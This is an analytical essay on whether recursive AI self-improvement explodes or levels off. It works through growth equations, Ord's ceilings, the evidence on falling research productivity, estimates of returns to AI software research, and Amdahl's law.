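| 0 | *λ* = 0.5, *β* = 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | *λ* = 0.5, *β* = 1 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| 1 | *λ* = 0.5, *β* = 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 55 |
| 1.5 | *λ* = 1, *β* = 0.5 | 4.0 | 16 | 400 | Infinite by year 20 |

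At *r* = 0, capability rises in a straight line and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. At *r* = 1, every doubling takes about seven years. At *r* = 1.5, the first doubling takes almost six years, the second about four and the third about three, and capability becomes infinite in year 20. A real machine might follow the early part of this curve, but it could not reach infinite capability.

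A passage on the LessWrong page for *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* calls the outcome above the threshold a "software singularity" and the one below it a "software fizzle". Progress doesn't stop in a fizzle, though, because the equation puts no ceiling on capability when *r* is below 1. Even a negative exponent only makes capability rise ever more slowly.

Exponential growth can also be slow. *Why AI may not foom* describes an AI that equals the world's AI researchers in 2080, after 80 years of research counted from 2000. If it adds one year's worth of progress each year to the 80 already made, its software improves by only a little over 1 percent a year and takes around 58 years to double. A commenter objected that the 2000 starting date was arbitrary. The same reasoning with a 2060 starting date would give a doubling time of about 14 years.

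These equations also leave out much of what a complexity barrier would affect. If *A* is the efficiency of software, a rise in *A* produces more AI researchers of the same quality. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as a rough lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But if one system can't combine certain facts, a million copies of it may not be able to either. Efficiency could therefore grow explosively while a complexity barrier still limited which problems AI could solve.

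### When difficulty rises exponentially

Difficulty might rise faster than any fixed power of capability. In the worst problems with interacting facts, for instance, each additional fact doubles the number of groups to check. A simple way to model this is

d*A*/d*t* = *kAe*^(−*A*).

The system still contributes research labour in proportion to *A*, but the work needed for each small gain grows exponentially. If capability again starts at 1 and rises at first by 0.1 a year, it takes this long to reach higher levels:

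| Capability | Time from the start |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 11 years |
| 3 | 30 years |
| 5 | 141 years |
| 10 | about 9,200 years |
| 20 | about 94 million years |

The system would keep improving forever, but after a century its capability is only about 4.6 and rises by about 0.01 a year, so an observer might well conclude that it was close to a ceiling. In Ord's equations, the time needed for each small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed of progress. As long as that speed stays above zero at every level, the system can reach any given level in a finite time.

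The choice of scale matters here as well. Let *B* be another measure of the same system, with *B* = *e*^*A*, so that each additional unit of *A* multiplies *B* by about 2.7. The equation then becomes d*B*/d*t* = *k* log *B*, which is Felten's model. As *A* rises from 1 to 10 over 9,200 years, *B* rises from 2.7 to about 22,000 at a nearly steady pace. The same system therefore shows exponentially rising difficulty when measured by *A* and slightly faster than linear growth when measured by *B*.

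### What it takes to produce a ceiling

A ceiling exists only if the speed of progress falls to zero at some level of capability. This can happen if a system runs out of possible improvements. A commenter on *Why AI may not foom* describes a program that is 25 percent as efficient as the best possible program for its task, and so can double its efficiency only twice. Another commenter replied that a better algorithm can bring much larger gains than polishing an existing one, and cited a field of physics in which programs had become about a thousand times faster. Programs do have a maximum efficiency, but nobody knows how far most AI software is from it.

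A ceiling can also arise if a growing system creates losses that eventually cancel its gains. Ord writes this as the gains minus a loss term that starts out small and later catches up. For example, suppose that an AI has to divide its labour between finding improvements and keeping its existing parts working together. Its labour grows in proportion to *A*, but the upkeep grows with *A*², perhaps because any two parts can interfere with each other. Then

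d*A*/d*t* = 0.1*A* − 0.01*A*².

Capability rises by 0.09 a year when *A* is 1 and by 0.25 when *A* is 5. The rate falls back to 0.09 when *A* is 9, and growth stops at 10 because upkeep absorbs all the labour. This is an ordinary S-curve, which looks exponential at first.

A high growth exponent doesn't remove this kind of ceiling. Gains of 0.1*A*^1.5 would lead to infinite capability in 20 years without the loss term, but the same losses would stop progress at 100. With gains of 0.1*A*^0.5, progress would stop at about 4.6. Only gains that grow at least as fast as the losses can avoid the ceiling. A laboratory that measured *r* early in the curve would learn how fast AI was improving, but not where it would stop.

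Walsh's and Naam's models both have a ceiling because the gain from each step falls to zero at a finite level of ability. In Walsh's series, each gain is half the remaining distance to 2, so the gain at 2 is zero. In Naam's model, each new mind has to repeat all the work that went into the last one, and at an ability of 4 this repeated work uses up everything the designer can do. Felten's model and Benthall's first model have no term that brings the gain to zero, so at worst they predict steady progress.

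So even if progress becomes "increasingly difficult", as Newman claims, it need not hit a ceiling. To establish one, he would also need to show that the gains run out, or that an AI system's complexity creates losses that grow faster than its ability to deal with them. His remark that new improvements tend to interfere with earlier ones suggests such losses, but he had no measurements of how quickly they grow.

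### How long each round takes

The equations so far treat self-improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped with the next one. In practice, an AI system has to design, train and test a successor before that successor can contribute. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and he argues that most models give it too little weight.

In the continuous model with *r* = 1.5, capability became infinite after 20 years. If improvements instead arrive once a year and nothing else changes, capability is about 53 after 20 years and about 5,900 after 25. It still grows faster than exponentially, but it never becomes infinite, because there are finitely many improvements before any date and each adds a finite amount.

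Infinite capability by a fixed date would require infinitely many rounds before that date, so the rounds would have to shorten fast enough for their total length to stay finite. If the first round took a year and each later round took half as long as the one before, they would all fit into two years. Rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on would shorten too slowly, because the sum of these lengths, the harmonic series, grows without limit.

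The size of the gains matters less than one might expect:

| Gain in each round | Every round takes a year | Each round takes half as long as the last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | Ceiling | Same ceiling, approached within two years |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | No ceiling, but extremely slow | Passes every level within two years |
| Capability doubles | Exponential growth | Passes every level within two years |

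In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described how self-improvement could speed up without limit. If AIs that do research took two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, they would then work twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year and the one after that half a year. If this pattern continued, their speed would be infinite after four years. Ord objects that making chips faster takes more and more work and that factories can't switch to a new generation instantly.

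He thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but developing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quick improvements change only a small part of the system, so they would soon stop producing gains if the slow parts stayed the same.

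A minimum generation time limits the pace of progress but doesn't cap capability. If every round adds the same amount and takes at least a month, capability eventually rises linearly. If every round adds the same percentage, growth eventually becomes exponential. Ord considers the second outcome quite plausible. He describes a possible path in which capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research, then speeds up as AI shortens the rounds, then grows exponentially at machine speed, and finally levels off.

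Progress could be very fast even without being explosive. Ord notes that if AI only made research ten times as quick, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### Which ceiling comes first?

Ord thinks that progress would level off somewhere, and he lists six kinds of ceiling:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents.
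- **Resources.** A mind that used the energy of a whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one that used a single star, but it would take a very long time to spread that far.
- **Type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- **Type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far below what another design could do with the same computing power.
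- **Training data.** Some knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on context, and an otherwise very intelligent system might have no way to learn it.
- **The starting point.** The first self-improving systems may have weaknesses that stop the process before it reaches any of the other limits.

A new type of chip or algorithm would raise some of these ceilings, but the limits of intelligence itself would apply to every possible design. Two self-improving systems could therefore stop at very different levels. Ord warns that an intelligence explosion could end far short of a perfect reasoner, though people sometimes assume it would end close to one.

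Newman's conjecture comes closest to a possibility that Ord mentions only briefly. Ord suggests that the losses that end an explosion might come from a system "straining under the growing size or complexity of the system", and that this could halt progress before the system was optimal in any sense. He doesn't estimate how likely this is or where it would happen.

The equations don't determine where the ceiling would be, because the level at which upkeep overtakes gains depends on how the system is built. In the example with a ceiling of 10, cutting the upkeep for each interaction to a tenth would raise the ceiling to 100. If engineers could divide the system into nearly independent parts, so that upkeep grew only in proportion to the system's size, there would be no ceiling as long as upkeep started out smaller than the gains. A complexity barrier of this kind would be near human level only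 if AI systems became too tangled to improve at about the point where they matched their designers, and the mathematics gives no reason to think that likely or unlikely.

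## What does AI's part in AI research show so far?

AI's future progress depends partly on how fast AI gets harder to improve and how much AI systems help with the work. Other fields have decades of data on the first factor. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms. It found that almost everywhere, effort was rising and each researcher was achieving less. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. A doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

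In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad dates that change to 1971–2014, so output per researcher halved about every ten years. He adds examples from medicine and farming. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

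Chips still kept improving throughout those four decades, so this record shows rising costs rather than a ceiling. However, *Below the Surface* (2026) notes that with Moore's law, physical limits and growing unit costs operate at the same time and are hard to separate.

Falling research productivity doesn't prove that good ideas are getting harder to find. The forum essay *Against the Burden of Knowledge* compares science to a car that burns more and more fuel, which may be because the road is getting steeper or because the engine is wearing out. Scientific institutions may be wasting the extra money spent on research, or good ideas may face more obstacles to becoming products.

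### The burden of knowledge

One explanation for the decline is close to the first half of Newman's conjecture, which concerns the growing number of facts to keep in mind. Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* that because nobody is born knowing what earlier generations discovered, new inventors must study for longer or specialise more narrowly as knowledge accumulates. If they specialise, they need to work in teams.

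Jones looked for these effects in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, and solo inventors became less likely to switch fields between patents. Teams were also larger in fields with deeper knowledge, which he measured by tracing each patent's citations back through earlier patents. He had to get the ages from a public website of birthdays, which covered only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and those inventors were not a random sample.

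For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who was perhaps the only person who knew how.

This burden should be much lighter for AI. Jones's argument depends on people absorbing knowledge slowly and being unable to transfer it directly, whereas a company can copy a trained model in full. Thorstad himself concedes that artificial agents handle large stocks of knowledge well. The patents show only that inventors have more to learn, not whether the facts interact more than they used to. The success of teams suggests that much of the work can still be divided among specialists.

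### Many combinations, few good ones

The economist Charles Jones (2022) addresses interactions more directly in *Recipes and Economic Growth*. In his model, an idea is a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of *N* ingredients, so there are 2^*N* possible recipes. Each recipe's value is drawn at random, and the economy uses only the best one found so far. Most recipes are useless, like chicken ice cream, an example attributed to the economist George Akerlof.

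If extremely good recipes are rare enough (in Jones's simplest case, the values of recipes follow an exponential distribution), the value of the best one grows only with the logarithm of the number tried. Twenty ingredients allow about a million recipes and 40 allow about a trillion, but the best of the trillion is only about twice as good as the best of the million. After *K* tries, the chance that the next recipe will beat all the earlier ones is about 1 in *K*.

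How this affects growth depends on whether researchers have to test recipes one at a time. If they do, and the number of tests grows exponentially, the best recipe improves only linearly. Jones gets exponential growth by assuming that the number of *ingredients* whose recipes people have evaluated grows exponentially. In that case, going from 40 ingredients to 80 takes no longer than going from 20 to 40, even though it adds about a trillion trillion recipes. Newman's conjecture amounts to doubting that anyone could evaluate so many recipes.

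Jones's model requires a growing flow of small ideas, while an older model predicted a constant flow of large ones. He finds some support for his model in the rising annual numbers of patents and scientific papers, but those numbers could also be rising because universities and companies reward patents and papers more.

The model assumes that each recipe's taste is independent of the others, so knowing how one tastes doesn't help predict the next. This resembles the sparse parity problem, in which a partly correct guess doesn't help find the answer. Real cooks do much better. Someone who knows that chicken and ice cream don't go together can skip the quarter of recipes that contain both.

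### Thorstad's argument and a reply

Thorstad uses the evidence on research productivity to argue against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. He argues that this "fishing-out" is a feature of the problem, so having machines do the research won't change it. Even a slow decline in productivity adds up over many rounds of improvement. If each improvement took 10 percent more work than the last, then after 50 rounds an improvement would take about 117 times as much work as the first.

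Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence, and says diminishing productivity may not matter much for progress that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" past current knowledge. His argument is therefore about sustained explosive growth, and would allow AI to pass human level comfortably and slow down later.

The main reply is that falling research productivity doesn't slow progress if the number of researchers rises fast enough. In the chip industry, for example, transistor counts doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, at one doubling every two years, while research effort doubled only about four times. That is roughly five doublings of transistor counts for each doubling of research effort. If each doubling of transistor counts had also doubled the number of researchers, research effort would have grown about five times as fast as needed to sustain that pace, despite the steep fall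 in productivity.

Unlike transistors, AI systems increasingly do research. Thorstad would answer that more hardware doesn't bring proportionally more intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. That is a fair objection, and the dispute then depends on how much a given increase in research improves the software, and how much extra research the improved software can do.

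### Returns to AI software research

The first quantity, which economists call the return to research, is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles whenever effort doubles, the return is 1. The return corresponds to the ratio *λ*/*β* in the growth models, where progress speeds up by itself when that ratio is above 1.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on a 2024 estimate by Erdil and colleagues, who found returns of around 1.25 for software in fields such as computer vision and computer chess. The modellers calculated a parameter from this estimate and gave it an uncertainty range spanning about a factor of ten. If that range is centred on their default value, the return could be between about 0.4 and 4.

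Most estimates of efficiency concern training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mainly uses how efficiently models run, which is more relevant to how many AI researchers a fixed number of chips can support. It pools four estimates and gets a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, while OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives a return of about 1.1. Only one of the four estimates measures running efficiency directly. Used alone, it would give a return of about 1.4, but it comes from a small set of open models over a short period.

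In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the return exactly 1. They call their calibration very rough. Company headcounts include many people who aren't researchers, and AI companies publish almost nothing about how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI agents.

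Most of these estimates are therefore close to the threshold, with error ranges that extend well to either side. They may also share a bias. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period they cover, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from bigger computers or depended on them.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose computing power stays at 100. Raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing unless computing power also grows. If real progress is even partly like this, AI systems that improved only their own software would gain less than we would expect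 from the historical figures.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how much AI would have to help for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by roughly 6.5 points when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. With a return of 1, the next 2.7-fold gain takes about 2.7 times as much research effort. Each extra point would therefore have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

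They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At 15 percent per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

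Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points. Both surveys relied on people's estimates of their own productivity, which can be wrong.

The 15 percent threshold is no firmer, because it depends on the return to research. The next table recalculates it for several estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list, still assuming that research effort triples each year:

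| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold (pretraining at small scale) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining at the largest scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages, a higher estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

The feedback would already be strong enough to sustain acceleration if the highest estimates of both progress and AI's help were right. With METR's survey figures, it falls short in every row. The feedback is therefore probably still too weak, but the evidence can't rule out that it is already strong enough.

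Feedback below the threshold can still make a large difference. If it is 60 percent as strong as the threshold requires (9 percent instead of 15), an improvement made by people leads to a second one 0.6 times as large, then a third 0.36 times as large, and so on. In proportional terms, all the improvements together add up to 2.5 times the original one. So Cunningham and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with METR's later judgment that help from AI probably explained most of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

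The feedback also seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite several figures from the companies themselves:

- Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared decisions that people and Claude made in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the models of 2025.
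- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that went to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI improves. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress because an agent can write many that nobody needs. The code grew eightfold while engineers claimed only a fourfold gain in productivity, which suggests that the line count overstates progress. OpenAI's figure measures what the company puts in, and each addition might bring less benefit than the last.

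The test of research decisions comes closest to measuring ability, but choosing well at one point in a project is easier than running the whole project. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents still failed at more than half of research tasks lasting two to eight hours.

### Does improving AI mean combining many parts?

The feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI could stop getting stronger if the remaining work is work AI does badly. Nathan Lambert made this case in Interconnects in 2026, based on his experience training models. He accepts that AI agents will become very good at improving a single number. In the autoresearch project, for example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let agents run training experiments to reduce a model's prediction error.

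But a leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and a change that improves one may make others worse. Lambert thinks more than 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He writes that the best researchers "make many scalable ideas work together". He also recalls that AutoML, software for choosing a model's design automatically, caused excitement when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022 but never changed how he worked.

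This is Newman's conjecture applied to AI development. Any two changes in a new model might interfere with each other, and a team that tests each change on its own will miss all of these interactions.

Lambert offers no measurements, but a result from the companies' own tests fits his argument. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, yet they solve few complex debugging problems. Optimisation provides a single score that shows whether each change helped, while a difficult bug may come from several parts of a program that work properly on their own. But the two tasks also differ in other ways, such as how often the solver gets useful feedback, and those differences may contribute to the gap in performance.

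Lambert also doubts that large numbers of agents will help much, because copies of the same model tend to produce the same ideas. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to fix a problem and each agent picks one at random. Ten agents will try between six and seven different ideas on average, and 30 will try more than nine. After that, additional agents mostly repeat ideas already tried.

A shared record of past attempts would prevent much of this repetition, since ten agents that could see one another's choices would cover all ten ideas. But it wouldn't provide an idea that none of them could think of. Human researchers repeat one another too, but their training and careers differ, so they are probably less likely to all miss the same ideas.

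People are another constraint. Lambert thinks a researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem, and that some researchers can make good use of 30 or 40. But he suspects very few could come up with 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. AI systems could start to choose the tasks themselves, but he expects them to run into the same problem.

One reader disagreed, arguing that new models will produce much better training data for their successors, especially in mathematics and programming, and that this will matter more than any complexity in the process. The objection is reasonable for subjects in which a program can check the data, but weaker when developers must balance many goals, as Lambert describes, because no single check can measure whether the model has improved overall.

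### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, including ten spent waiting for a training run that nobody can shorten. If AI did the other 90 days' work instantly, the project would still take ten days, so no AI, however capable, could make it more than ten times as fast.

Lambert and Thorstad both use this argument, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. If a share *f* of the original time is fixed and the rest goes *s* times as fast, then

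overall speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

| Speed-up of the other work | Overall, if 10% is fixed | Overall, if 50% is fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 3.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 1.98 times |
| No limit | 10 times | 2 times |

The law helps explain why large gains in coding can coexist with modest gains in research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, writing code four times as fast makes the whole job only 1.6 times as fast.

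The fixed share can change, though. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists ways around a shortage of computing power for experiments, including better predictions from small experiments, experiments and methods that need less computation, and methods that need no experiments. If the ten days of waiting became five, the limit would rise from tenfold to twentyfold.

Like a minimum generation time, Amdahl's law limits the pace of research but not how far it can go. But the same arithmetic can also limit the improvements themselves. Suppose two processes each use half of a model's computation, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process ends up needing almost no computation, the total falls by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI improves the parts it is good at, then slows when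 the other parts dominate.

### Do self-improvement loops level off?

A stronger claim is that AI systems left to improve themselves soon stop getting better. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) state in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that "most autonomous self-improvement loops exhibit rapid asymptotic saturation". This would be important evidence for a barrier if they had counted or run such loops, but they rely mainly on earlier studies.

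The paper cites Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers. Its gains levelled off after a few rounds. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, who found that models of the time couldn't correct their own reasoning without outside information about the right answer, and often did worse after trying. It draws too on research on model collapse, in which successive models trained on their predecessors' output lose the variety of the original data.

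These results support the narrower claim that a model soon stops improving when it judges its own work with no outside check. It is unsurprising that Self-Refine levels off, because its underlying model never changes. By contrast, an AI that redesigns its successor's training can run the new method and measure the result. According to the paper, the Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the more advanced systems, still depends on external benchmarks and on criteria that people designed.

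Even where a loop levels off, poor feedback explains it at least as well as complexity does. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize instead that current models lack a sufficiently complete description of themselves, like the one von Neumann's machines need to reproduce. If they are right, today's models are below a threshold like von Neumann's, and a system that passed it might keep improving.

### Telling complexity apart from other limits

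If AI research slows down, a shortage of computing power is an obvious possible cause. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other development work. If thousands of AI researchers had to share the same chips, most of them might spend their time waiting. Economists' estimates of how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips have been inconclusive.

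Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could find out how much labour and computing power limit their progress by randomly giving some teams more labour and others more computing power. A much cheaper method would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The same approach could identify other limits. If chips stand idle until an experiment finishes, the limit is the length of experiments. If finished work piles up until someone approves it, the limit is human review, and more reviewers or better automatic checks would help.

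A complexity barrier should instead make it harder and harder to get changes to work together, even if researchers and agents still find changes that work on their own. Suppose ten changes each make training 2 percent more efficient when tested separately. If they don't interfere, together they should make it about 22 percent more efficient. If the actual gain is 8 percent, most of the benefit was lost when they were combined.

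Some loss is normal when changes are combined, because two of them may fix the same weakness. It would be stronger evidence of a complexity barrier if the loss grew with each new generation of models, even when researchers had plenty of chips and time to adjust the combination. The figures Anthropic and OpenAI have reported on AI's part in their research don't include this comparison, although both companies probably have the test results needed for it.
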